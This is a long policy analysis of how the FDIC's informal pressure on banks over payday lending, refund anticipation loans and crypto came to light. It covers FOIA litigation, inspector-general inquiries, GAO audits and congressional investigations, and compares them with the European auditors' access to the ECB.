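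The FDIC settled in February 2026, agreeing to pay $188,440 in legal fees and promising not to withhold supervisory documents by category. The promise does not narrow Exemption 8, so the FDIC can still withhold a letter after examining it. The FDIC's *FY 2026 FOIA Log* (2026) shows that on 27 February 2026 the agency closed a History Associates request for pause letters, granting it only in part. The settlement also does not bind the OCC or the Federal Reserve. The best test of the promise will be a request for letters that the FDIC's present leaders have written.

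The law on withholding entire documents is still unsettled. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Reyes sits, declined to rule for either side over the HSBC monitor's report. Ten months later it accepted the Justice Department's detailed case for withholding all of it. That decision is on appeal, and in July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and allies filed a brief urging the appeals court to keep the report secret. If the appeals court upholds the decision, agencies will have a model for defending a complete refusal, provided they do the detailed work that the FDIC skipped.

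### What the check depends on

Coinbase could afford two years of litigation. It hired Gibson Dunn, one of the country's largest law firms, and the fee payment may well have covered only part of the bill. According to Grewal, Coinbase had also managed to keep its banks, while smaller crypto firms had not, so the firms with the strongest complaint were the least able to pursue it. The banks that received the letters could not lawfully publish them and had good reason not to sue their supervisor.

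Requesters who do not sue can wait a long time. The FDIC took almost three years to close an Associated Press request from March 2023 about Silicon Valley Bank, and more than three years to refuse a request for records about Park Avenue Bank. In the year to March 2026, the agency moved lawyers from other work to deal with a significant increase in requests. Litigation can also expose individuals to unwanted contact. In May 2025, Reyes told a member of the public not to contact the FDIC's lawyers in the case or their families.

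The Act gives access only to records, so it cannot reveal a request that an official made by telephone and never wrote down. According to the FDIC's log, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked for records of calls between the FDIC and the White House Situation Room from 2021 to January 2025. Another requester asked for any order in August 2025 telling examiners to postpone or scale back consumer-compliance examinations. Both received the answer "No Records", which could mean that there were no such calls and no such order, or that nobody kept a record of them.

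Agencies can also lose records. Coinbase brought a parallel lawsuit against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on the same day and before the same judge, over the SEC's treatment of crypto companies. It ended in July 2026 with a payment of $150,000. The SEC also agreed to change its record-keeping rules because it had lost the previous administration's communications about crypto enforcement, according to American Banker's *SEC settles Coinbase FOIA suit over crypto records* (2026). Coinbase won't get the lost communications, though the new rules may protect future records.

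## Inspector-general investigations

Unlike someone who makes a freedom-of-information request, an inspector general can question the people who took part in a call or meeting and can read the unredacted file. The FDIC's inspector general published two investigations of pressure on banks, in September 2015 and February 2016. They covered some of the same officials and events, but the first was mild and the second was scathing, mostly because the investigators asked different questions.

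### What an inspector general can demand

Congress set up the present inspector-general system in 1978. An inspector general works inside an agency, hires his or her own staff, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lets the office see all of its agency's records, regardless of other laws, unless Congress has passed a law that names the inspector general and limits the access. An inspector general can therefore see examination reports, ratings and supervisory letters immediately. The main exception is federal grand jury material, which the Attorney General can refuse to release.

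Inspectors general can subpoena documents from companies and individuals, and they can put witnesses under oath. Their general subpoena power does not extend to testimony, so a former official can decline to talk. The FDIC's former head of risk supervision never answered repeated requests for an interview in 2015. In the inquiry published the next year, investigators tried to find out who had ordered lower ratings for two banks, and a person whose name is redacted declined an interview.

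An inspector general cannot order an agency to change anything. The agency's head must decide what to do about each audit recommendation within six months and should finish the work within 12 months of the report. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general lists the failure in every half-yearly report to Congress until the work is finished. If officials unreasonably refuse to hand over information, the inspector general must first tell the agency's head, even if the head is the one refusing. The inspector general also may not publish anything that another law keeps confidential.

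Agency heads normally may not stop an inspector general's audit or investigation. The Secretary of the Treasury, the department that includes the OCC, is an exception. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary may halt an inquiry to protect certain sensitive information, including policy deliberations whose disclosure could significantly influence the economy or markets. A decision to steer banks away from a whole industry, such as crypto, might fit that description. The Secretary must give the inspector general written reasons, which the inspector general must send to Congress within 30 days. The chair of the Federal Reserve has a similar power over market-sensitive deliberations. The section on the FDIC does not give its chair this power.

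### The Operation Choke Point audit

In October 2014, 35 members of Congress asked the FDIC's inspector general to investigate the agency's role in Operation Choke Point. Two months later Gruenberg, the FDIC's chairman, asked the inspector general to review the actions of five current and former officials whom a congressman had accused of letting personal and political views interfere with their work. The FDIC Office of Inspector General responded to both requests in *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015).

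The auditors worked from December 2014 to July 2015 and interviewed 166 people, 106 of them current or former FDIC staff. They examined the agency's supervision of 23 banks, which they chose by judgement and not at random, and spoke to executives at 19 of them. The other four banks declined. The FDIC handed over more than 423,000 emails, too many to read, so the auditors chose which ones to review.

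Many of the auditors' findings favoured the FDIC. A few of its employees had talked to Justice Department lawyers about the operation, but the auditors called the agency's involvement "inconsequential to the overall direction and outcome". They found no evidence that the FDIC had used its published list of 30 high-risk types of merchant to target banks. Executives at 18 of the 19 banks knew of the article containing the list, and those at four of the 18 had taken it as discouragement from serving such merchants.

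The FDIC supervised 4,138 banks at the end of 2014, and the auditors looked at 23 of them, about one in 180. They found no pressure on those banks over listed merchants other than payday lenders, but acknowledged that they could not project this finding onto the rest. Even if the 23 banks had been chosen at random, finding no cases would be statistically compatible with pressure at up to about 12% of banks, or roughly 500.

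The auditors also had to rely on the FDIC's ombudsman for some of their evidence. The confidential line the agency opened in January 2015 had received 18 communications by late July. One bank alleged that officials had pressed it not to deal with payment processors and payday lenders, and another said it had left FDIC supervision because of pressure to close processors' accounts. The ombudsman judged both complaints unsubstantiated and withheld the banks' names from the auditors as confidential. Congress strengthened inspectors general's right of access in December 2016, which might have made such a refusal harder to defend.

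The findings on payday lending were more serious. Three of the six regional directors believed that executives in Washington expected them to discourage banks from facilitating payday loans. The other three thought the business was acceptable if a bank followed the rules. The former Atlanta director wrote to a senior colleague that he "literally cannot stand pay day lending", and told his staff to report any bank "even remotely involved". The auditors concluded that the five officials had not pursued agendas of their own and, on payday lending, had acted on "a widely-held understanding that the highest levels of the FDIC disfavored" such services.

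This clears the officials of the worst accusation, but it is worse for the agency. The FDIC could discipline an employee who acted on a private dislike, but employees who act on what they think their superiors want may never receive an order that an investigator could find in the files. The Chicago director, for example, said he pressed the bank to drop its payday lender because of how he perceived senior management's views.

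The FDIC accepted all three of the audit's recommendations. It agreed to clarify its policies on products other than deposit accounts, to check later whether its new approach was working, and to make sure its guidance adequately defined moral suasion. In December 2015 it addressed the last recommendation by removing the term "moral suasion" from its guidance.

### The refund-loan inquiry

During the audit, the inspector general's staff came across another product, the refund anticipation loan, which is an advance on a taxpayer's expected refund, usually arranged in a tax preparer's office. The bank lends the money, minus fees and a finance charge, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends the refund straight to the bank. Customers could have cash the same day, but consumer groups considered the loans predatory. Congress's audit office reported in 2008 that the annual rate could exceed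 500%, while FDIC lawyers calculated a rate of about 24% for one bank's 2010 programme. The three FDIC-supervised banks that still offered the loans in 2010 had lost little on them. Two had written off no more than 1% of the loans in any year since 2007, and the third less than 1.5%.

The *Report of Inquiry* on these loans went to Gruenberg and to the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee in February 2016. On 15 March the FDIC Office of Inspector General posted the executive summary and said the rest was too sensitive to publish. The committee's website has a fuller version that omits the names of the banks and most of the officials. The redactors also removed nearly all the ratings but missed one line that shows what happened to one bank's score.

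For the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Inquiry into the FDIC's Supervisory Approach to Refund Anticipation Loans* (2016), investigators reread the audit's 166 interview summaries and interviewed 25 people, including 12 examiners or supervisors in the field and regional offices. They also searched certain officials' emails from the relevant weeks and obtained a retired official's handwritten notes, then used this evidence to build a timeline.

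In February 2008, consumer groups complained about one of the banks to Sheila Bair, then the FDIC's chairman. "Why are we allowing these RALs?" she asked her staff, referring to refund anticipation loans. The loans were legal, and in a 2009 conversation an official acknowledged that this left the agency little means of stopping them. By February 2010 the FDIC had nevertheless told all three banks to plan their exit from the business. It wrote to one of them, which the auditors labelled Institution C, without first identifying any weakness in that bank's controls.

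In August 2010 the IRS announced that it would withdraw the "debt indicator", which told lenders whether the government would keep part of a refund to cover debts such as unpaid child support. This strengthened the FDIC's argument about risk, and it asked the banks how they would manage without the indicator. When a first review suggested that two banks' plans could control some of the risks, officials in Washington narrowed the question and asked again. One reviewer told the investigators that he had thought Bank C's plan reasonable. On 3 February 2011 the FDIC told Bank C that it could not continue safely, and six days later the bank agreed to stop after that year's tax season.

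### Ratings, threats and 400 examiners

Banks A and B held out longer. Their examiners had proposed an overall CAMELS rating of 2, which is satisfactory, after inspections in the second half of 2010. Officials in Washington pressed for lower scores, and Bank A's fell to 3. State officials, who had examined Bank A jointly with the FDIC, disagreed about the rating and issued a separate report. The Chicago Regional Director told the investigators that Bank A had not deserved its final score for management, although it was on the borderline. Editors changed the text to match the lower scores. Bank B's examiner had written that its capital and liquidity were strong. In the published version, they were satisfactory but exposed to risks from the bank's tax products.

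In July 2009 the FDIC added a database field showing whether the examiner disagreed with a changed rating, because the inspector general had asked in 2008 for better records of rating changes. For Bank A, an official drafted an entry about the disagreement and asked a colleague, "Is this innocuous enough?" For Bank B the entry was "No", meaning that the examiner had not disagreed. A later inspector-general report found that this was wrong. The examiner and his case manager both told the investigators that he had disagreed.

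On 14 February 2011 an FDIC lawyer met Bank B's directors. According to an FDIC employee's summary, he said Washington would bring the agency's full force against the bank unless the board immediately agreed to stop offering refund loans. FDIC staff present remembered him saying that bombs would drop, or that there were bombers in the air. He also said that if the bank left the business, the rest of the examination findings were negotiable, including unfair changes to customers' mortgage rates that were unrelated to refund loans. The directors agreed that evening. One FDIC employee later considered using the agency's whistleblower guidance, but decided a complaint would achieve nothing because Washington wanted the result.

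A few days earlier, the same lawyer had weakened Bank B's negotiating position by disclosing confidential supervisory information about another bank. That bank's parent company had publicly traded shares, so the inspector general referred the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission and contacted the bar associations in the states where he was licensed. The investigators found no sign that anyone at the FDIC had disciplined him for the disclosure.

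The lawyer's second-level supervisor wrote "Excellent!" the day after the meeting, although he later said he had not yet heard how the lawyer had behaved. The immediate supervisor said he had counselled the lawyer about his behaviour, but the investigators found no written record of the counselling. They did find that the lawyer had received a $1,350 cash award in December 2011 for good work.

The FDIC then concentrated on Bank A. On 15 February, in a year when it was dealing with 92 bank failures, it sent about 400 examiners to 250 tax preparers in 36 states for a two-day review. It had planned similar visits to Bank B's preparers but cancelled them when that bank's directors gave in. Bank A sued in March, but settled in December by leaving the business permanently and paying a $900,000 penalty. On the day it paid, FDIC staff asked for approval to raise its compliance rating by two steps.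 Eight days later it was on the list of banks that could bid for failed banks, which its managers had long wanted.

Nobody found an order from the top to force the banks out. According to the retired official's notes, which he described as paraphrase, Bair said in October 2010 that she would support staff who wanted to drive the banks out with an impossible standard. A month later she asked why staff had dropped a gradual exit and warned them that the FDIC had no power to regulate interest rates. Another official said the board members' opposition was "more of a feeling he got from them". This closely resembles the belief about payday lending that the auditors had found.

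### The FDIC's rebuttal

The FDIC's head of risk supervision and its general counsel replied on 17 February 2016 that the supervisory record supported the agency's actions and that staff had followed policy. Their reply makes several good points.

Examiners had criticised two of the banks since 2004 for breaking lending law and supervising their tax preparers poorly, and both had less-than-satisfactory compliance ratings by 2008. One had nearly doubled its network of preparers by 2004 and nearly doubled it again by 2011, to more than 11,000. Larger banks were leaving the business, and the FDIC feared the business would move to the small banks that remained. The officials also noted that the inspector general had urged supervisors, after earlier bank failures, to act on weak management before losses appeared. Washington had applied that advice when it lowered the ratings. The visits to tax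 preparers also uncovered real violations. Bank A had coached preparers' staff to give scripted answers, and its vendors had moved up to 4,300 Social Security recipients' accounts without their consent.

The officials conceded that one former employee had been "overly aggressive". The summary of their reply that the FDIC released does not mention the missing record of the examiner's dissent or the disclosure of one bank's secrets to another. The seriousness of the violations is also hard to reconcile with the upgrade in December 2011, when staff did not consider the results of the 400-examiner review. The FDIC's claim that Bank A kept expanding is only partly right. The bank signed up national chains between the 2009 and 2010 tax seasons but dropped so many independent preparers that its total fell by 257.

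The banks may well have managed the loans badly, which would have justified the FDIC in demanding better controls and perhaps in bringing a case to close the programmes. But its own lawyers thought a case based on safety would probably lose. The agency kept using threats and offers, and no judge ruled on whether the loans were unsafe.

### Why the two reports read so differently

The refund-loan episode was worse than the payday case, which involved nothing like the threats to Bank B's directors. That only partly explains the investigators' harsher account, because the 2015 audit had already described the meeting with Bank B and the 400 examiners in calmer language. The auditors called the lawyer's approach "confrontational", while the investigators later wrote that he had "abusively threatened" banks. The auditors reported that the visits to tax preparers had supplied evidence for new charges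 against Bank A, but the investigators concluded that the FDIC had used the visits almost entirely as leverage in the negotiations.

The two teams were answering different questions. Congress had asked about the FDIC's role in a Justice Department operation, and that role was small. The word "inconsequential" in the summary described only that role, but a reader could easily have taken it as a verdict on all FDIC pressure on banks. The auditors also tested the agency's conduct against its legal powers. Most conduct was likely to pass, because the law let the FDIC act against any practice it considered unsafe, and no regulation defined "unsafe or unsound" until 2026. The auditors accordingly found the treatment of the three refund-loan banks within the FDIC's authority. The investigators asked how officials had used that authority.

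The investigators also had a narrower scope than the auditors. With five years of supervision and 423,000 emails to cover, the auditors had little chance of following each decision from start to finish. The investigators followed three banks and could concentrate on a few weeks for the decisive events. They also had the summary of the February meeting and the retired official's notes. Auditing standards may also have contributed, since auditors must tie each finding to an objective, while investigators can present a narrative.

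House investigators judged Choke Point much more harshly than the auditors did. The auditors' evidence supports some of that criticism, especially on payday lending, though their main finding does not. Anyone requesting an inspector-general review should therefore ask whether officials pressured firms over lawful business, and how, before asking whether they had the authority to do so.

The investigators had an awkward relationship with Gruenberg, who as FDIC chairman had general supervision over the inspector general and had been vice chairman during the campaign against the loans. The retired official's notes from October 2010 record a colleague saying that Gruenberg thought a draft order would let Bank A stay in the business. Gruenberg told the investigators he did not recall hearing that Washington had influenced the ratings. They put both points in the report and sent a copy to the House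 committee, which is good evidence of their independence. But Gruenberg still chaired the board that would decide how to respond.

### How late the findings came

| Investigation | Conduct | Report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choke Point audit | Letter to the Chicago bank, February 2013 | September 2015 | 2 years 7 months |
| Refund-loan inquiry | Meeting with Bank B, February 2011 | February 2016 | 5 years |
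| Crypto evaluation | First pause letters, March 2022 | October 2023 | 1 year 7 months |

The audit took about nine months and the refund-loan inquiry about six, but most of the delay came before either began. Bank A's chief executive complained to the FDIC's ombudsman in July 2010 and to the whole board in February 2011, the day after the tax-preparer visits began. Bair asked managers to look into the second complaint, but they did not fully describe the lawyer's behaviour. The inspector general's review began only after Congress asked about Operation Choke Point, a separate matter.

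By the time the inquiry appeared, the lawyer had been gone for more than four years and Bair for nearly five. Banks A and B had signed orders barring them from returning to the business. The usual five-year limit on federal civil penalties was also running out for anyone who might have traded on the secrets the lawyer disclosed.

Under a rule publishing supervisory records after two years, the summary of the Bank B meeting would have become public on 14 February 2013, one day before the FDIC's Chicago office sent its letter urging another bank to drop a payday lender.

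### What the FDIC changed

The FDIC's board answered the inquiry on 11 March 2016. It promised to review the limits on moral suasion, how employees could report improper instructions, how banks could seek redress, and its own procedures. It also hired outside lawyers to advise on whether anyone should be disciplined.

Both of the banks that resisted had appealed against their ratings and included complaints about staff, but the appeals lapsed when the FDIC started formal enforcement, so nobody considered them. In one reform, the agency undertook to review such complaints even when the appeal itself was ineligible. In July 2016 it proposed changing the point at which formal action blocks an appeal, according to ABA Banking Journal. It also published draft guidance on lending through third parties such as tax preparers. In 2010 the FDIC had drafted a policy on refund loans but never issued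 it, so the banks had to infer the agency's position from general guidance and private letters.

The harsher of the two reports made no formal recommendations because it was an inquiry, not an audit. The inspector general therefore had little to enforce under the statutory deadlines for acting on audit recommendations. Instead, the office asked the FDIC to respond within 60 days. In *IG statement before the Committee on Financial Services* (Gibson, 2016), acting inspector general Fred Gibson promised a House subcommittee that his office would keep monitoring the agency.

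The reforms mostly concerned paperwork, communication and appeals. They did little to stop employees from guessing what their leaders wanted, although the auditors had warned in 2015 that managers' reply did not address how executives' statements affected staff. The FDIC was sending the pause letters six years after the inquiry.

### Who can dismiss an inspector general

Inspectors general have strong powers but weak job security. The president appoints those at the largest agencies with the Senate's consent. The 1978 law, in the version posted by the DoD Office of Inspector General, requires the president to choose them "without regard to political affiliation". The president can dismiss them but must give Congress 30 days' notice. Since December 2022, the notice has had to include detailed, case-specific reasons.

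On 24 January 2025, President Trump's White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities, without giving Congress the required notice. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, who was also handling the pause-letter lawsuit, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. On that reasoning, the notice rule can delay a dismissal by a month and require an explanation to Congress, but it cannot prevent the dismissal.

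The three bank supervisors' inspectors general have different protections.

| | FDIC | Treasury (covers the OCC) | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Federal Reserve itself |
| Who can dismiss | The president, after notice to Congress | The president, after notice to Congress | Two-thirds of the Board of Governors, after notice to Congress |
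| Can the agency's head stop an inquiry? | No | Yes, on listed grounds and with written reasons | Yes, on a shorter list of grounds |

The Federal Reserve's arrangement makes it harder for a president to remove an inspector general who is investigating pressure that the White House favours, but it lets the officials who run bank supervision choose who investigates that supervision. At the FDIC, the chair cannot dismiss the inspector general or block an inquiry, but the president who nominated the chair can remove the inspector general.

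Vacancies can also weaken the office. The Treasury's last Senate-confirmed inspector general retired in 2019, and the post still had no confirmed holder at the time of the January 2025 dismissals. An acting inspector general who hopes the president will nominate them for the permanent post may choose safer subjects. But Gibson was the FDIC's acting inspector general throughout both investigations, during a vacancy that lasted from 2013 until January 2017, and he signed the harsher report.

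An administration can weaken an inspector general's office by cutting or withholding its funds, without dismissing anyone. The president's budget must show the amount the inspector general requested from the agency's head next to the president's own figure. If the president's figure would substantially hinder the office's work, the budget must also include the inspector general's objection. This lets Congress see the cut and reverse it. The rule does not help if the White House refuses to release money Congress has already approved. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that serves all the inspectors general and runs Oversight.gov, which publishes their reports. That site and several inspectors general's own websites temporarily went offline.

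## Access for Congress, parliaments and state auditors

A president can dismiss an inspector general but not a committee of Congress. A committee can also question officials in public, compare the files of several agencies and change the law. Its access to confidential supervisory files depends largely on which member asks. Agencies generally accept that a committee chair may see them, but may treat a member of the minority party much like any other citizen.

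### What Congress may see

The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act limit what the public can see, but they do not bind Congress. Section 552(d) says the Act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023) traces this clause to the 1960s, when the Act's sponsors wanted to make clear that a law about the public's right to know did not affect Congress's own rights. So although Exemption 8 gave the FDIC grounds to refuse Coinbase the pause letters, it would not have justified refusing them to a congressional committee.

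The clause removes one excuse for withholding records but does not require officials to hand anything over. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* notes that it leaves open whether another rule might protect a record, such as executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some internal deliberations confidential. If officials refuse a request, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. If they defy it, the House or Senate can hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the same president, decides whether to prosecute. Most disputes therefore end in negotiation.

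A committee's request can also reduce what the public sees. If Congress makes clear that it intends to control an agency's written reply to a committee, the reply can count as a congressional record, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. A committee could therefore learn about improper pressure on a bank and, through the wording of its own letter, keep the agency's explanation from the public.

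### What the Government Accountability Office can audit

Section 714 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code requires Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to audit the FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and gives it access to their records and staff. The GAO may take what it considers statistically meaningful samples of bank examination reports, along with the examiners' working papers and correspondence.

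The right to draw a random sample is valuable because it lets auditors generalise to all banks. The FDIC's inspector general chose 23 banks by judgement, so it could not generalise from them. If the GAO picked 300 of the FDIC's roughly 2,700 banks at random and found no sign of pressure in their files, it could be 95% confident that such signs existed in the files of no more than about 1% of the banks.

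The same law sets several limits:

- The GAO may examine an open bank on site only if the bank's supervisor consents in writing. A supervisor accused of pressuring a bank could therefore keep the auditors out of it.
- Its general audits of the Federal Reserve may not cover monetary policy, including discount-window lending.
- It may not publicly identify an open bank, or most customers of any bank, open or closed.
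- In audits of the Fed's emergency lending programmes, it may not reveal borrowers' names even to Congress until the Fed has published them. It must release its full report a year after a programme's authorisation ends.

Apart from the last limit, the confidentiality rules do not stop the GAO from telling the responsible committees what it has found. They also do not authorize the agencies to withhold information from those committees "or any member" of them, which on its face includes minority-party members.

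The GAO can recommend changes but not order them. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the GAO published a letter repeating an earlier concern that the FDIC does not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. The GAO was concerned that supervisors may grow too close to banks, the opposite of the problem in Chicago.

### The House report of December 2014

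A congressional committee can check one agency's testimony against another's files, whereas an inspector general has a right to the records of only one agency. In January 2014 Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, and Jim Jordan, who led one of its subcommittees, asked the Justice Department for its papers on Operation Choke Point and received 853 pages. In April the FDIC's acting general counsel, Richard Osterman, told a House hearing that his agency had no substantive involvement. But the FDIC appeared in the Justice Department's papers as a "partner agency". On 9 June the two congressmen raised this with the FDIC and asked for its own documents. Osterman returned in July and acknowledged that FDIC staff had communicated and cooperated with the department.

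The FDIC handed over more than 7,500 pages of letters to banks, emails and memoranda, with the banks' names redacted. Issa and Jordan sent similar requests to the Federal Reserve and the OCC in October, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Issa, Jordan Probe Federal Regulators' Role in Operation Choke Point* (2014).

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'*, published on 8 December 2014, House Oversight Committee staff concluded that the FDIC had targeted lawful industries and that senior officials opposed payday lending on personal grounds and had tried to use supervision to stop it. Emails showed that one official wanted the list of high-risk merchants on the first page of a formal letter to banks so that readers would "get the message". Another wanted Gruenberg's letters to Congress to mention pornography whenever they discussed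 payday lending. The final letter to banks dropped two sentences from a draft, one telling banks to judge each relationship on its own facts and the other acknowledging that some of the listed merchants might be legitimate.

Nine months later the FDIC's inspector general published an audit covering the same officials and many of the same emails.

| Question | House staff report | Inspector general's audit |
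|---|---|---|
| How close was the FDIC to Operation Choke Point? | It was an active partner | A few staff had contact with the Justice Department; two lawyers spent about 50 hours on it between them |
| Did FDIC lawyers use the Justice Department's database? | Yes, over several months | They obtained access, but said an FDIC legal executive had told them not to use it |
| Where did the list of merchants come from? | Nobody at the FDIC recorded a rationale | It reflected the payments industry's own view of risk |
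| Why did officials oppose payday lending? | Personal dislike | A shared understanding that the agency's leaders disfavoured it |
| How many banks did it affect? | More than 80 ended relationships with payday lenders | The FDIC had raised concerns about payment processing at three |

The auditors have better evidence on the Justice Department than the House Oversight Committee does. They had the lawyers' time records, while the committee cited an email showing that the lawyers were getting access to the database but no evidence that they used it. The auditors also compared the list of merchants with the policies of six payment companies, including Visa and PayPal. For all but two types of merchant on the list, at least one of the companies treated the merchants as high-risk or refused to handle their payments, so the list was less arbitrary than the House staff thought.

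Neither figure for the number of banks is reliable. The House staff took theirs from a newspaper article about the payday lenders' lawsuit, and the auditors counted only cases that FDIC executives or regional status reports had mentioned. The House staff understood the purpose of the list better. The emails show that the officials who drafted the letter wanted bankers to notice the list. The auditors wrote that they had found no evidence that the FDIC used it to target banks. When Wainstein asked what this meant, he learned that it referred only to how staff chose which banks to discourage. The finding left open whether staff had targeted banks on other grounds.

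The two inquiries also depended on each other. The auditors read every page that the FDIC had sent to Congress, and their review of five named officials began after a congressman complained about them two days after the House report. But Congress's role made the inspector general's office less likely to open a special inquiry, which examines individuals' conduct as well as an agency's policies. According to Wainstein, the office chose an audit instead partly because it routinely answers Congress that way, on the theory that members are comfortable with auditing standards. Members who want to know who gave an instruction would do better to ask specifically for a special inquiry.

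### The email that the search turned up

On 6 March 2014, after a telephone call, an FDIC field supervisor in the Atlanta region emailed a bank executive who had asked about payday lending. The bank was considering processing payments for a Native American group that planned to offer payday loans online. The supervisor promised close scrutiny from the FDIC and the state regulator, including in-depth reviews of the bank's money-laundering controls and computer systems. The supervisor warned that even with proper controls, "your reputation could suffer," and said the board should send its plans to the regional director if it still wanted to go ahead.

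The FDIC had issued guidance the previous September to correct the impression that it discouraged such business, but evidently this had not changed practice in every field office. Nobody senior noticed the email for six months. In September 2014, staff found it while searching the agency's emails to answer a request from Congress. The Atlanta regional director, who had not known about it, contacted the executive on 10 September to explain that the FDIC did not prohibit payday lending. FDIC officials later told the FDIC Office of Inspector General that the supervisor had cited guidance that did not apply, and that only the regional office should send messages of that kind.

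The committee had not asked about this bank and did not know it existed. The search worked because FDIC officials had to read their own staff's emails before outsiders did, and it produced a correction three months before the House staff published their report on the FDIC. A supervisor could get the same benefit without waiting for Congress by searching the emails of a few randomly chosen field offices each year. Neither search would have found anything if the supervisor had made only the telephone call and put nothing in writing.

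The House staff quoted the sentence about reputation and concluded that no amount of risk control would have satisfied the FDIC. That conclusion goes too far, since the same email told the bank how to submit its proposal. The staff's account also leaves out the regional director's correction. The auditors later printed the whole email, so readers can judge the warning for themselves.

### The crypto records

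Ten years later Congress had more trouble getting records from the FDIC. On 16 December 2024 the House Financial Services Committee (2024) complained that the agency had not fully answered several requests. The oldest, from 23 September, was for communications among regulators about banks that hold crypto-assets for customers, and about the FDIC's decision to stop taking part in joint work on crypto. In the same months a judge was making the FDIC give a private requester its pause letters. The committee had a stronger legal claim than the requester because no exemption applied to it, but it had no judge to impose a deadline.

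The committee also ordered the FDIC to preserve its records. A month later, in *Document Preservation*, a letter to Gruenberg dated 16 January, Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) reported that, according to whistleblowers inside the FDIC, staff were destroying material about the agency's crypto activities. The whistleblowers also said that managers were monitoring who looked at the material, to stop anyone from giving it to the Senate before it was destroyed, and had threatened some employees with legal action. Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, demanded that the destruction stop and warned of criminal referrals. She told the FDIC to keep everything since January 2022, including material it classed as confidential supervisory information or did not regard as an official record. She sent a copy of the letter to the agency's inspector general.

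No published finding appears to have confirmed or refuted the allegation. The FDIC's release of 175 documents three weeks later shows that much of the correspondence survived, but not that the file was complete. A numbered log of contacts with banks would have made the allegation much easier to test, because an investigator could have looked for entries with no matching document.

On 27 February 2025, after the FDIC's leadership had changed, the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked the agency to provide by 13 March unredacted copies of the 175 documents, the 25 pause letters already public and any other correspondence it had reviewed. The committee's letter praised the acting chairman, Travis Hill, and described a bank that gave up its crypto plans within nine days of the FDIC asking to visit, after which the agency cancelled the visit.

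The banks' names are the most useful part of such a request. A committee that knows them can ask the bankers what officials said by telephone, which it cannot learn from the redacted file. In December 2025 Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee published a report, written by one party's staff as in 2014, that accused the previous administration's regulators of cutting crypto firms off from banks.

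### The European auditors' dispute with the ECB

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, may examine only the "operational efficiency" of the ECB's management, and the two institutions disagreed about what that phrase covered. In 2016 the auditors reported that the ECB had withheld many of the documents they needed for their first audit of its supervision. In 2018 they made a similar complaint about their audit of how the ECB handles banks in crisis. The ECB argued that the material lay outside the auditors' mandate.

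In 2019 the European Court of Auditors and the ECB agreed on a memorandum of understanding about the auditors' access to supervisory information. In 2023 the auditors published a report on how the ECB supervises banks' credit risk, based on an examination of its work on a sample of banks.

The wording of the mandates explains much of the difference from the United States. The law on the GAO gives it access to all of a supervisor's records except those it lists, so a supervisor that refuses has to cite an exception. The European auditors could examine only one subject, and the ECB could argue that each disputed document fell outside it. A legislature that wants an auditor to see supervisory files should list what the auditor may not see and open the rest.

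Members of the European Parliament have narrower access. Under the regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor, the chair and vice-chairs of the responsible committee can ask the head of ECB supervision for confidential discussions.

### Briefings for a few legislators

US intelligence agencies have long briefed Congress in closed sessions. The law generally favours disclosure. Under the U.S. Code's *Providing information to Congress*, even the provisions that protect undercover agents' identities give no authority to withhold information from Congress or its committees. For especially sensitive covert operations, however, the president may at first inform only eight members: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees.

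The arrangement's main strength is that it includes both parties, but the members who attend may be unable to do much with what they hear. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that, as neither a technician nor a lawyer, he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or outside experts. He put a copy of the letter in a safe and released it in December 2005, after the press had revealed the programme.

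A supervisor's need for secrecy seldom justifies tight limits on legislators' access. Legislators reviewing pressure on banks need the original letters and logs, because officials can choose what to mention in an oral briefing. They also need at least a few staff who know banking law and are allowed to read the same records. Giving access to members of both parties would make it harder for the majority to publish only the records that suited it.

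### Partisanship, leaks and the minority

Legislators often look for evidence against the other party. In March 2016 a House subcommittee questioned the FDIC's acting inspector general, Fred Gibson, about the refund-loan inquiry. The House Financial Services Committee's *The FDIC's Targeting of Refund Anticipation Loans* (2017) is the record of that hearing. The Republican chairman, Sean Duffy, described abusive officials imposing their own judgement on lawful banks. The senior Democrat, Al Green, replied that the events were five years old and resolved, that disciplinary action had followed, and that banks perhaps should not let tax preparers arrange their loans. Gibson's evidence supported Duffy on the loans, which had lost the banks little money, but Green was right to question how the banks made them. Despite Green's claim about disciplinary action, the inquiry had found no sign that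 anyone had punished the lawyer who disclosed another bank's secrets.

Partisan motives are also useful, because they give legislators a reason to investigate. Neither inspector-general investigation would have begun when it did without the request from Congress. The best protection against a slanted report is to publish whole documents with it, as the Oversight Committee did in an appendix in 2014. A harder problem arises when one party controls both the committee and the agency, because the majority then has little reason to investigate.

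Supervisors worry more about leaks. Congress has hundreds of members and thousands of staff, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they disclose in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that he was immune for doing so. A member who disclosed a weak bank's rating in the same way could start a run on the bank.

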